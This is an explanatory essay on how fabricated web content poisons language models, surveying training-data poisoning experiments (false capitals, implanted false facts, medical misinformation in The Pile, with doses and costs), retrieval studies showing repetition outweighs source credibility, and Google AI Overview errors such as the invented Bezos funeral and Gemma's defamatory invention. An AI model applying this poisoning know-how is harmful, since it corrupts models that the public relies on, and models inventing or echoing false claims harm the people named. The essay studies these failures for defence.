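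In a smaller test, Tian and Rizoiu asked one of the models for the currency used in Chile's capital, and it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they asked it to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then the euro. Across 231 such questions to three models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when asked to name the capital first, and once when asked for the answer alone. Only four questions, all of them from one model, met the strict conditions for a fair comparison, so the test doesn't show how common this is. It does suggest that a model writing out its intermediate steps could use a false fact that it wouldn't use in a short answer.

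A much larger experiment found that false facts affected tasks more strongly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on one false claim at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, in forms such as news articles and textbooks, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set of documents gave the usual temperature for baking a cake as 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. The researchers then asked the models for things like code for a smart oven. The models consistently used the false facts in such tasks, except for the most absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity.

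The variety of the documents seems to have mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and compared paraphrases of one description with documents generated from many different prompts. Models trained on either set did about equally well on direct questions, but the varied documents had much more influence on tasks that used the fact indirectly. That may be one reason the capital-city statements, which followed five sentence patterns, had so little influence on the game. The two experiments also differ in model size, amount of text and type of task, so comparing them can't establish that variety was the reason.

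Fabricated pages probably fall between these two extremes. Dozens of near-identical articles about one celebrity resemble the paraphrases, but a story that spreads to several networks will appear in more varied forms. Plausibility also helps the operators. Slocum and colleagues found that believable false events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to a rival league, were easier to implant than claims that contradict basic science. Even so, the models usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before they favoured a false claim, far more than most invented stories have.

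### Correction with true statements

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether training a model on the truth corrects a falsehood it has learned. They first trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on text in which false capitals had replaced every true statement about 11 countries, then on the same text with the true capitals restored. They repeated this for a total of three runs, with different countries and seeds.

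The correction worked on direct questions, where the models favoured the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of comparisons. But in the game they picked the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly less than the 12.5 percent expected by chance. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4 percent after the same correction.

The sequence of false training and correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of yes-or-no question about these countries, rather than leaving a hidden belief in the false capitals. Before the correction, the falsely trained models had picked the true capital in 81 to 94 percent of games. After it, they chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. Their answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random. They answered "true" 50.1 percent of the time when that was correct and 49.0 percent of the time when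 it wasn't. They also did badly on questions where the true and false capitals were in the same group, so that believing either one would lead to the same answer.

The result also rests on one small model and one type of fact. The researchers began with nine pairings of a model with a type of fact, such as atomic numbers or postal abbreviations for American states. They dropped six because the models could not play the game well enough at the start. In two of the remaining three, at least some models that had not been trained on false statements also fell below the required standard after the correction, so the researchers could not attribute the loss to the false statements.

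The false statements did much less damage when they appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. In that version, the training text had 465 true statements about each country and 1,000 false ones. After correction, the models favoured the true capital in 98.8 percent of comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. They did better than the matched models in some runs and worse in others.

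The corrected models still showed some trace of the false capitals. They favoured the true capital by a much narrower margin than models with no false training. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital in the game, the corrected ones did so on 125 of 165 boards and the others on 72.

For well-known facts, the second version better reflects the web, because a false page about the capital of France would appear alongside many true ones. An invented accident fits neither version, because there may be no true statement for it to replace or appear alongside until the person concerned denies it.

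### The share of false text

In experiments by Churina and colleagues, models favoured the false answer in under 10 percent of cases when a tenth of the text was false, and in over half when nearly all of it was. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest reached the highest rate, about 64 percent. The text covered 52 facts, such as the fastest animal and the atomic number of gold, in the styles of news, encyclopaedias, forums and social media. Unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

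Models usually favoured the true answer for a long stretch of training, then switched to the false one within a few checkpoints. When the text was entirely false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of 12,000 training steps. A developer who tested a model shortly before it switched could get a reassuring result that soon stopped being true.

Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify their false answers. Early in training, the models gave fluent explanations, for example that helium has four protons (it has two). Later they kept the false answers, but their explanations broke down into fragments and repeated phrases. Here too, a short answer was a poor guide to what the model could do with the same fact. However, the training text covered almost nothing but these 52 facts, and a model trained on such narrow text might lose some fluency anyway.

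The false facts carried over only partly into Russian. As training went on, the models also answered fewer questions correctly in Russian, but they gave more unclear answers and fewer planted ones than in English. An English story about a celebrity could therefore make a model less reliable in another language without making it repeat the story there.

### Medical falsehoods in a pretraining corpus

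Both of these studies added false text to a model that had already learned a great deal. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) instead put false text into the pretraining corpus. According to TechSpot, they worked with The Pile, a widely used public corpus, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medication. About 4.5 percent of the documents in The Pile mentioned at least one of these topics. The team replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields with false medical articles generated by GPT-3.5. The resulting models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful statements on other medical subjects.

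The team then cut the false articles to 0.001 percent of the training data. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of the answers still contained incorrect information. A review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8 percent increase in harmful answers at the same proportion. Both figures could be right, since only the second measures a change. But neither source gives the error rate of a model trained without the false articles, so the 7 percent figure alone doesn't show how much harm they did.

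A dose of 0.001 percent can be a lot of text. The team estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. At 500 tokens per article, that is 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues used the same total for each of their false claims. A content farm could afford this, but it would have little reason to publish 40,000 articles about the same illness.

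Ordinary tests did not detect the change, as the altered models did about as well as the others on five medical benchmarks. Tian and Rizoiu offer an explanation from their own work. They taught a model the false claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body, and it then favoured that side on all 12 questions designed to check this. In a general benchmark of 14,042 questions, only six mentioned the spleen. Two of those were about its location, and the model answered both correctly. Its overall score was 0.2 points below that of a model trained on true statements about the spleen.

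Instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference from the larger models in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but TechSpot reports that it did not repair the medical models. The difference might come from the type of claim or how each team measured harm. Alber and colleagues had more success with a separate program that compares medical statements in an answer with a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, says the program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. No such database exists for the private lives of celebrities, and one could not easily cover newly invented events.

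### From the experiments to a commercial model

The bushfire dose of 1.76 percent was small for an experiment but would be very large for a pretraining corpus. In a training run of 6 trillion tokens, it would be about 106 billion tokens on one false story. The capital-city game used an even higher concentration, with false statements making up about 35 percent of the tokens for the two smallest models. Even the lowest medical dose would require 120,000 articles of 500 tokens each in a 6-trillion-token run. The Facebook network that targets Canada has published more than 120,000 posts, but they cover many different people and events.

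The share of text about an event that comes from false posts may matter more than these percentages. The bushfire experiment is fairly realistic in that respect, because each model had seen a hundred short passages about an event and probably little else on it. The timing is less realistic, because the researchers questioned the models right after training them on the posts.

The models were also fairly small. The largest in the game had 48 billion parameters and used only about 3 billion at a time, and the bushfire model was far smaller. Size alone did not predict how much the game choices changed, since Gemma was more affected than a Qwen model with a sixth as many parameters. These results give little basis for guessing how a much larger commercial model would behave.

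The bushfire results also come from a single family of claims, which is unusual because the false version used a genuine police figure. This let the researchers separate the number from the wording. A story about an invented death has no such figure, and might be easier or harder for a model to learn. There is also no evidence that people wrote the bushfire posts for money. They may have believed the story or wanted to make a political point.

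Tian and Rizoiu say they are not suggesting that any deployed model was trained on these posts. Since Facebook blocks most crawlers, the claim about 183 arsonists would more likely reach a commercial model through news sites and blogs that discussed it. Many of those pages presumably quoted the claim to correct it, so a model would be trained on the false account and the true one together.

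## When true and false accounts compete

A model that trains on both a true account and a false one tends to learn whichever is more common. Small models, at least, also seem more likely to learn the true account when the false pages each give a different version than when they all give the same one. Similarly, when a chatbot retrieves pages that contradict each other, how often a claim is repeated can affect its answer more than who published it.

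### Problems with a right and a wrong solution

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Right and wrong solutions had the same format, so a model couldn't use frequency or style to choose between them.

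The usual way to measure a preference, comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one, is misleading when an error can take many forms. Here, a random slip could have produced 12 different wrong solutions to the average problem. A model might be able to find the correct solution but not predict which slip will appear. If it reproduces the frequencies in its training text, it gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one about 4 percent. The correct solution would then win every comparison even though the model has no preference for the truth.

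Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written. If that total is *w* and the probability of the correct solution is *c*, the correct solution's share is

$$\frac{c}{c + w}$$

The imaginary model scores 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), or 50 percent, however many forms the errors take. A higher score means a model favours the correct solution more than its frequency would justify, but a lower score is harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't learned the mathematics will also score badly.

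| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Same, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Only the largest of these models favoured the correct solution over random errors, by nine points. The usual comparison would have put that model at 87.4 percent. With a second set of problems, the share at that size was almost the same, 59.4 percent. The smaller models' low scores probably don't show a preference for errors, because these models also gave a lot of probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in training. In a related test with no errors in the text, the smallest model's share was only 64.1 percent, while the largest model's was 99.7 percent.

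When the false solutions all followed a single rule, no model consistently gave the correct solution a higher probability. The correct solution came out ahead slightly less than 50 percent of the time, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text gets a higher probability. Among solutions of equal length, the figure was close to 50 percent. Krestnikov later trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on a larger set of problems. In these models, the correct solution came out ahead 54.5 to 56.8 percent of the time against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent against a false rule, so the advantage of the truth didn't obviously grow with model size.

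The type of error also affected what the models wrote. When the 86-million-parameter models had to solve 500 test problems themselves, those trained with random errors got 52.8 percent right, compared with 35.5 percent for those trained with a false rule.

### When false solutions are the majority

Preference for a consistent false rule rose quickly as the rule became more common. When Krestnikov raised the share of solutions that followed the false rule to 60 percent, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons. When the share was 80 percent, it did so in 90 percent. The usual comparison is fair here because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem.

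Random errors were much less effective, even when they outnumbered correct solutions. In another test, the 86-million-parameter model was trained on four different wrong solutions for every correct one. Frequency alone would have given the correct solution a 20 percent share, but its share was 36.1 percent. If the four wrong solutions had split the rest equally, each would have had about 16 percent, and the correct one would have been the most likely answer.

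Krestnikov also tried ordinary prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Half of the training text kept the original names and half had false ones. When each name always had the same replacement, such as "Japan" for "France", the models favoured the true paragraph in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of comparisons. When the replacements were random, the models favoured it in about 70 percent, but that figure can't be interpreted. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace, which allows so many false versions that even a model with no preference for truth would pick the true paragraph in nearly every comparison.

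### The compression explanation

The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has largely withdrawn. Training a model to predict text is closely related to compressing that text. A model can store a false rule in little space but has to memorise random errors one at a time, so it might favour the truth over random errors because the truth takes less space. If so, a model should favour a false rule less when the rule takes more space to store.

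Two experiments at first seemed to support this, but the share did not rise in either. In one, Krestnikov picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two raised the models' success in the usual comparison from 47 to 79 percent, but the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent, so the second rule had only split the probability of the wrong solutions. In the other experiment, a single false rule contained between one and 64 stored numbers. In the largest model, the share was 55.6 percent with one number and 51.3 percent with 64.

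The one-number rule is also an exception to the finding about consistent errors. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the later steps correct. Although the rule was completely consistent, models of every size favoured the correct solution. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this, so it isn't clear which false rules a model will favour as much as the correct one.

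The share did change when the model could predict the error. Krestnikov let a digit in the problem determine which of ten errors appeared, a pattern the models could learn. The share of the correct solution fell to 43 to 45 percent in the larger models, compared with 53 to 57 percent when they could not predict the error. However, the correct solution was still more probable than the particular error that the digit selected, with about 65 percent of the probability in most of these models. The models may have become less sure of the right answer without moving towards the false one.

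### Copied stories and separate guesses

These results suggest that false stories invented independently may partly cancel each other out, while one false story copied across many websites may not. This is an inference from small models trained mostly on mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

Part of the effect arises because false accounts that disagree split their share of the pages. Suppose a corpus contains ten pages about a death, and five correctly say the person fell. If the other five each give a different cause, a model that reproduces those frequencies gives the fall 50 percent and every other cause 10 percent. If all five say the person was stabbed, the two causes are tied. This splitting makes the usual comparison a poor test of whether a model favors the truth, but it still helps the person asking, who normally gets only one answer.

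The nine-point preference for correct solutions might not apply to facts about people. A model can work out that 2x + 11 is wrong from rules learned on thousands of other problems, but it can't work out from such rules how a particular student died. For an invented death or lawsuit, splitting may be the only protection, and it works only if the corpus also contains a true account.

By this reasoning, the fabricated Kelce quotation is more dangerous than the fabricated obituaries of Matthew Sachman, because pages repeated the quotation word for word, while obituary sites often give different causes of death. Deduplication reduces this difference by removing exact copies. The worst case is probably a story that many sites have rewritten, because the versions can all survive deduplication and still agree.

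A consistent falsehood may have less influence on a model if it conflicts with other text. In one variant, Krestnikov linked the false solutions to checks in other kinds of problem, and the models then favoured the correct solution in 60 to 71 percent of comparisons. The paper doesn't give the share for this variant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A false report of someone's death might likewise have less influence if other pages report the person's later interviews and concerts.

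### What is true and what sounds true

Invented stories usually sound plausible, so it matters whether a model judges claims by truth or by plausibility. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that models can switch back and forth between the two during pretraining.

Wen and colleagues tested copies of two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus, saved at different points in pretraining. The test begins with obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. A model could get all of these right by relying on either whether a claim is true or whether it sounds true. The test then moves to 564 claims where the two differ. For example, a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there, though that sounds false, and frogs are not reptiles, though many people think they are. The models repeatedly switched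 between following truth and following plausibility instead of improving steadily, even after training on trillions of tokens.

Accuracy in these tests can swing widely during training. In a test of simple arithmetic, the example answers happened to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, which could lead models to continue the sequence instead of doing the sum. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 got 81 percent right after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none right after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 percent right after 2.21 trillion.

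Ordinary noise does not seem to explain this. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable over the same period, and one more step of training barely changed the models' answers. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings in the arithmetic test but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and more general ways of answering compete for limited space in the model, and that the most recent training text affects which one the model uses. They could steer the arithmetic results in either direction by choosing the text for further training, but did not report trying this with the truth test.

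A model could therefore have learned facts that disprove an invented story and still judge the story by how it sounds. It is uncertain whether this affects finished chatbots, because the truth test used models that developers had not yet tuned for conversation. Some differences between saved copies of a model do survive later training. Wen and colleagues gave two copies from the same pretraining run identical training in mathematics. Afterward, one answered 36.3 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly and the other 29.8 percent.

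### Learning which sources to trust

A person who catches a website inventing a death will probably doubt its other stories. A model has more difficulty learning this from pretraining, because the text usually arrives without a source label. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, argues that a model must distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. All the models tested were far from perfect, although larger size, more reasoning and better tuning helped in some combinations.

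Some evidence suggests that models can learn about reliability anyway. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that other training text confirmed than from sources it contradicted. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model could learn to separate true from false statements without labels. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, telling true from false helps a model predict what comes next. The very small model in that study first memorised individual facts and learned the distinction only later.

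Content farms could make that distinction harder to learn if their websites mix invented stories with real news, as the Facebook pages do. A true sentence on such a site is weak evidence that the next one is true.

An experiment with larger amounts of false text found little sign that the sources named in a text affect whether models adopt its claims. Slocum and colleagues took the documents they had used to implant false claims in a 70-billion-parameter model and changed the people and institutions mentioned, so that some versions named well-known authorities, some invented ones and some none. These changes made no difference to how strongly the model adopted the claims. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests, though the rewritten documents were also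 more generic.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, which gave models evidence about which sources were right. The documents that Slocum and colleagues used all supported the same claim, so they gave the model little evidence that a famous institution was more reliable than an invented one. A web corpus is somewhere in between, because it contains evidence about a large newspaper's record but probably very little about a hoax site that has existed for three months.

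Developers could help by attaching a page's web address to its text during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that this makes training more efficient, and hypothesizes that models may learn to prioritize useful sources. But labels describing a page's topic worked about as well, so the benefit may come from grouping similar pages and have little to do with trust.

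Source labels might also be of limited use when a question doesn't mention a source. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026), models trained on the recorded behaviour of different kinds of agent learned to use labels identifying the agent. Without a label, they followed the most common behaviour in their training data. If facts work in the same way, a chatbot asked about a celebrity without mention of a source would give the most common account, even if it had learned which sites were unreliable. But the experiment used a toy task and did not involve facts about the world.

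### Sources in the prompt

Retrieval can show a chatbot where a claim comes from, because it supplies the name of a page along with its text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how such names affect 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, so the models could not rely on earlier knowledge. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between them. The researchers measured how much its answer shifted when they added source names. They also reversed the order of the tables, since models often favour a particular position.

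The models generally preferred information from government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

All the sources were invented, including newspapers with names such as "The Herald" with a fictional place in front, so the models were responding to the type of source and not to its record. A hoax site with a newspaper-like name could get the same benefit. The person the hoax is about might be at a disadvantage, because people often post denials on their personal social media accounts. Jason Kelce posted his denial on X, although professional fact-checks supported it.

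Models seem much worse at telling a reliable news site from an unreliable one. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that one of 132 real news sites with known reliability ratings gave a certain figure. When the same figure was attributed to two different sites, the models moved their answers further towards it for the more reliable site in only 51 to 52 percent of comparisons, where chance would be 50 percent. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

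Part of the problem is that the models made little use of their ability to judge a site's reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked them to rate each site, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real ones. Asking for the rating first made the models somewhat more sensitive to reliability, but the correlation between a site's real rating and how far they changed their answers was still only about 0.09. Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that moved their answers closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so later ones may behave differently.

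The models also made the best use of outside claims on subjects they already answered accurately. They would probably do worse on the private people and minor celebrities in invented stories, since their own answers about such people are less likely to be accurate.

Telling a model that a source is unreliable may not be enough either. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with the prediction of a source that was supposedly right 25 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Both models still shifted towards the source's answer, even when the prompt said that the source was never right.

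### Repetition against credibility

In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the models' preference for official sources was easy to reverse. The researchers kept one table from a government agency and presented the conflicting claim from social media in three ways. The table below gives the average change in the models' source preference, compared with showing each claim once.

| How the social media claim appeared | Change in percentage points |
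|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
| One table credited to two different users | 6.17 |

Repeating the text of a claim influenced the models much more than increasing the number of people who supported it. All 13 models chose the social media claim over the government's when the table containing the social media claim appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same person. A second user who agreed added less than four points to that effect. When the prompt credited two users but showed their table only once, the models kept their original preference for the government's claim.

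This could be a serious weakness when a chatbot retrieves several pages from one network. A model may treat ten copies of an article as stronger evidence than one correction from a better source, even though the copies are not independent reports. However, the experiment repeated tables exactly and did not test rewritten stories. It also required an immediate choice, so a chatbot that reasons about its sources before answering might do better.

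Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but in most cases it was still strong enough to upset the original ranking.

Additional training worked better. The team trained a copy of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The copy learned to answer both prompts the way the original model answered the one without the repetition. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, in a test that set a government agency's claim against one with no source.

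The drawback was that the training weakened the preference for the government in that test, from 29.6 to 21.5 points when nothing was repeated. In a test against social media users, however, the preference rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the team tried it on only one small model. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would have been simpler in this experiment, but that is difficult with real pages that tell the same story in different words.

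A chatbot could also tell the user that its sources disagree instead of choosing between them. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to the experiment, nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20 percent or less, even though nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in longer answers. They gave three newer models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, sets of web pages that disagreed on 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They split each answer into claims and checked every claim against every page. For about half of the claims, at least one page supported the claim and another contradicted it. A claim that acknowledged both sides did not count as contradicted, so the models were often stating one side as if nobody disputed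 it. Two prompts that asked for more balanced answers changed the proportion by less than two percentage points.

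## The false account of Jackie Bezos's funeral in Google's AI Overview

In August 2025, people who searched Google for the funeral of Jackie Bezos, the mother of Amazon's founder, could find an AI Overview with the false claims that Elon Musk had attended and the rapper Eminem had sung. Reporters matched these claims to particular web pages, which is rare for false claims in a widely used product. Bezos had died only a week earlier, so the model had almost certainly not learned the story in training.

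### The week of the funeral

Jackie Bezos died on Thursday 14 August, aged 78, after a long illness with Lewy body dementia. After her son Jeff announced the death on Instagram, newspapers could report on her life but not on her private funeral, which had not yet taken place.

Parapolitika, a Greek news site that credits the Daily Mail, describes two of the other websites that made up stories about the funeral. One, BBCmovie.cc, had AI-generated pictures of Musk with a hand on the shoulder of a tearful Jeff Bezos. The other published a story on Wednesday, presumably 20 August, about a stranger in a black suit and a wool beanie: "The man removed his sunglasses. It was Eminem." The Facebook networks use the same method.

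The AI Overview dates from Thursday 21 August, according to Particle.news' *Google Corrects AI Overview That Falsely Claimed Eminem Performed*. It described a ceremony with family, friends and prominent guests, at which Eminem performed "Mockingbird". On Friday, news outlets published photographs of the real service, a small ceremony at a funeral home in West Miami. Jeff Bezos attended with his wife, Lauren Sánchez, and other relatives.

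Google fixed the result over the weekend. The new text described Jackie Bezos's death at home with her family around her and quoted her son's Instagram post. A Google spokesperson said the vast majority of AI Overviews were high quality and met the company's standards for accuracy.

The two accounts differ slightly on timing. Parapolitika reports that false information appeared in the AI results several days before the ceremony, while Particle.news dates the overview to the day before the photographs came out. The answer may have been online for some time before anyone recorded it. I have found no estimate of how many people saw it.

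### The pages behind the answer

Particle.news names three sources for the false claims: BBCmovie.cc, av.colofandom.com and a Facebook post with AI-generated images. The sunglasses story may have been on av.colofandom.com, but neither account says so. It is also unclear whether the overview linked to all three or reporters found some by searching.

Still, the match is good evidence of copying. A model generating a guest list without a source might well have included rich friends, but it would be unlikely to name Eminem by chance the day after a website did.

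It is unknown who ran the sites or how they made money. The story resembles those that other operators publish for advertising income. But visitors to BBCmovie.cc reportedly got warnings about a possible security threat, so the site may have made money from scams or malicious software, perhaps alongside adverts. The error was probably collateral corruption, since a tearful scene with pictures is more naturally aimed at people than at AI models, but nobody has asked the people who wrote it.

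### Where retrieval could have failed

Google does not publish how it chooses pages for an AI Overview, and the reports do not include the search terms or the full set of pages the model received. The explanations below are therefore inferences, and more than one could be right.

The simplest explanation is that the funeral was a data void. Google listed "not having a lot of great information available" as one of the usual causes of earlier mistakes in *AI Overviews*, a post from May 2024. Before the service, no true account of it could exist. But there were reliable pages about the death, and an answer based on them, like the corrected overview, would have been accurate and only slightly incomplete. So the shortage of good pages explains why the false ones ranked well, but doesn't fully explain why the system used them.

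BBCmovie.cc may also have benefited from having a famous broadcaster's initials in its name, since Schuster and colleagues found that models favor newspapers. If the name mattered, it probably affected how the model wrote the answer rather than how the page ranked in search, because search engines have better signals for ranking, such as links from other sites. Only Google could have tested this, by repeating the search with the same page at a different address.

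The apparent agreement between two websites and a Facebook post may have helped too, since repetition can sway a model. I doubt that more than one page was needed, though, because there was no better source on who attended.

Finally, the summary removed most of the signs that a careful reader would have noticed. Someone who opened BBCmovie.cc would have seen an odd address, a security warning and suspicious photographs. A model that receives only the extracted text gets neither the warning nor the photographs. By Parapolitika's account, the overview showed some caution by mentioning "reports" of surprise guests and an alleged speech, but it stated the song as fact. (The wording may have changed a little in translation.) The word "reports" could even have made the summary more misleading, because it suggests that the information came from journalists.

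### Three errors with other causes

Similar false answers about named people can have different causes. Dave Barry, an American humorist, searched for his own name and found an AI-generated answer that correctly mentioned his Pulitzer Prize but said he had died on 20 November 2024. PPC Land's *Google AI incorrectly declares journalist Dave Barry dead* explains that the system had confused him with another Dave Barry, a political activist from Dorchester. This could have happened without a hoax, even if every page involved was accurate. However, the activist died in 2016, so the mix-up doesn't explain the date.

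Ed Hope, a British doctor who makes videos under the name "Dr Hope's Sick Notes", complained in 2025 about the claim in an AI Overview that he had been suspended for selling sick notes. Hope said that he had never been under investigation. He suspected that the system had combined the name of his channel, a break from posting videos and a scandal involving another doctor. His explanation is plausible, but only Google could confirm it.

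The third error concerned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On 12 August 2026, Google's results for his name included a card that gave that day as his date of death. In *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, McNeal (2026) traced the error to a vandalised Wikipedia page. According to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Business Insider, someone added a false claim at 9:47 Greenwich time that Altman had been killed, and an editor removed it at 10:29. The page had 22 edits that day. Google said that nobody at the company had changed the result by hand and that vandalism of public sources could affect what its search displays.

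The card was a knowledge panel, a box of basic facts that Google assembles from many sources, not an AI Overview. OECD's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, still classifies the error as an AI failure. Anyone using such databases to count false AI answers should check which product was involved.

Both the Altman and Bezos errors began with a false page, but the Wikipedia page had a public edit history and volunteers watching it. The volunteers reversed the malicious edits within 1 to 43 minutes, according to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site. The foundation presented this as evidence that the volunteer system works. The system did work for Wikipedia, but Google's copy still reached the public. A hoax site has no such volunteers, so its owner can leave a false page up indefinitely.

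### Telling the causes apart

Someone who finds a false claim about themselves in an AI answer can usually narrow down the cause in a few steps.

1. **Save the answer.** Keep the full text, the links, the search terms and the time, because the next search may give a different answer.
2. **Look for the oddest detail.** Search the linked pages, then the wider web, for something specific such as the song title. If a page made the same claim about the same person before the answer appeared, the claim was probably copied. Later pages don't count, since they may be news reports about the error.
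3. **Check the page's history.** If the source is Wikipedia or another site that the public can edit, look through its old versions. A false claim that somebody added shortly before the answer appeared points to vandalism.
4. **Search for the claim without the name.** If it is true of a namesake, the system probably confused two people. If parts of it are true of several unrelated people or companies, the system may have joined them together.
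5. **Consider invention last.** If none of these searches finds anything, the model may have made up the claim.

A link beside a sentence doesn't prove that the sentence came from that page. About one in nine factual claims in AI Overviews is unsupported by its cited source, according to an analysis that Petrova (2026) describes in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

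It is hardest to establish that a model invented a claim, because an ordinary search that finds no source can't rule out a page that has since been deleted. A likely example of invention is the false allegation of sexual misconduct that Google's Gemma model generated about the American senator Marsha Blackburn. OECD's *Google Suspends Gemma AI After Defamation Incident Involving U.S. Senator* (2025) records that Google withdrew the model from AI Studio, its platform for developers, after Blackburn complained. An error can also have more than one cause. The namesake explains why the answer about Barry reported a death, but the model might have invented the date.

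### What correction achieved

Google fixed the false Bezos overview within days. According to Parapolitika, the new text left out the guests but didn't say the earlier version was wrong, so it did less to help people who had already read that version. Neither report of the incident mentions Google removing the hoax pages from its search results, so another chatbot could have found them afterwards.

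Barry's experience was worse. After he reported the error, the system first removed accurate details of his career but kept the false claim that he had died. It then replaced his achievements with those of the activist. A correction form may be a poor tool for this kind of mistake, because deleting a sentence doesn't help the system match each fact to the right person.

The best remedy for a vandalised page is to correct the page itself. After the Altman edits, Wikipedia allowed only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits to change the page. If the false claim was copied from a hoax, the person it concerns can ask the website to delete the page, but an anonymous operator has little reason to reply. If the claim was confused, joined or invented, there may be no page to correct, and the person can only ask the company that produced the answer to fix it.

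### The Munich ruling

A German court has considered that last situation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop making a series of false claims about two related publishing companies in AI Overviews. The overviews had connected the publishers with scams and subscription traps, but the first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and didn't mention the publishers.

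On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a formal demand for a correction by letter and email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. At some point the answers improved and began to warn users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business.

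Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does, and should be liable only after someone had pointed out an obvious violation. The court instead treated the overviews as Google's own statements, because an AI Overview has its own wording and structure, and these overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It added that Google could at least compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting the people who wrote them.

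The court also found that it didn't matter that users could follow the links and check. It compared an overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, for which a newspaper publisher can be liable even if the article corrects the impression. It added that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages over claims that those pages didn't make.

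The change in the overviews did not end the case, because Google had given no binding promise and the old text might return. Each further violation can now cost up to 250,000 euros. The court also declined to limit the order to Germany.

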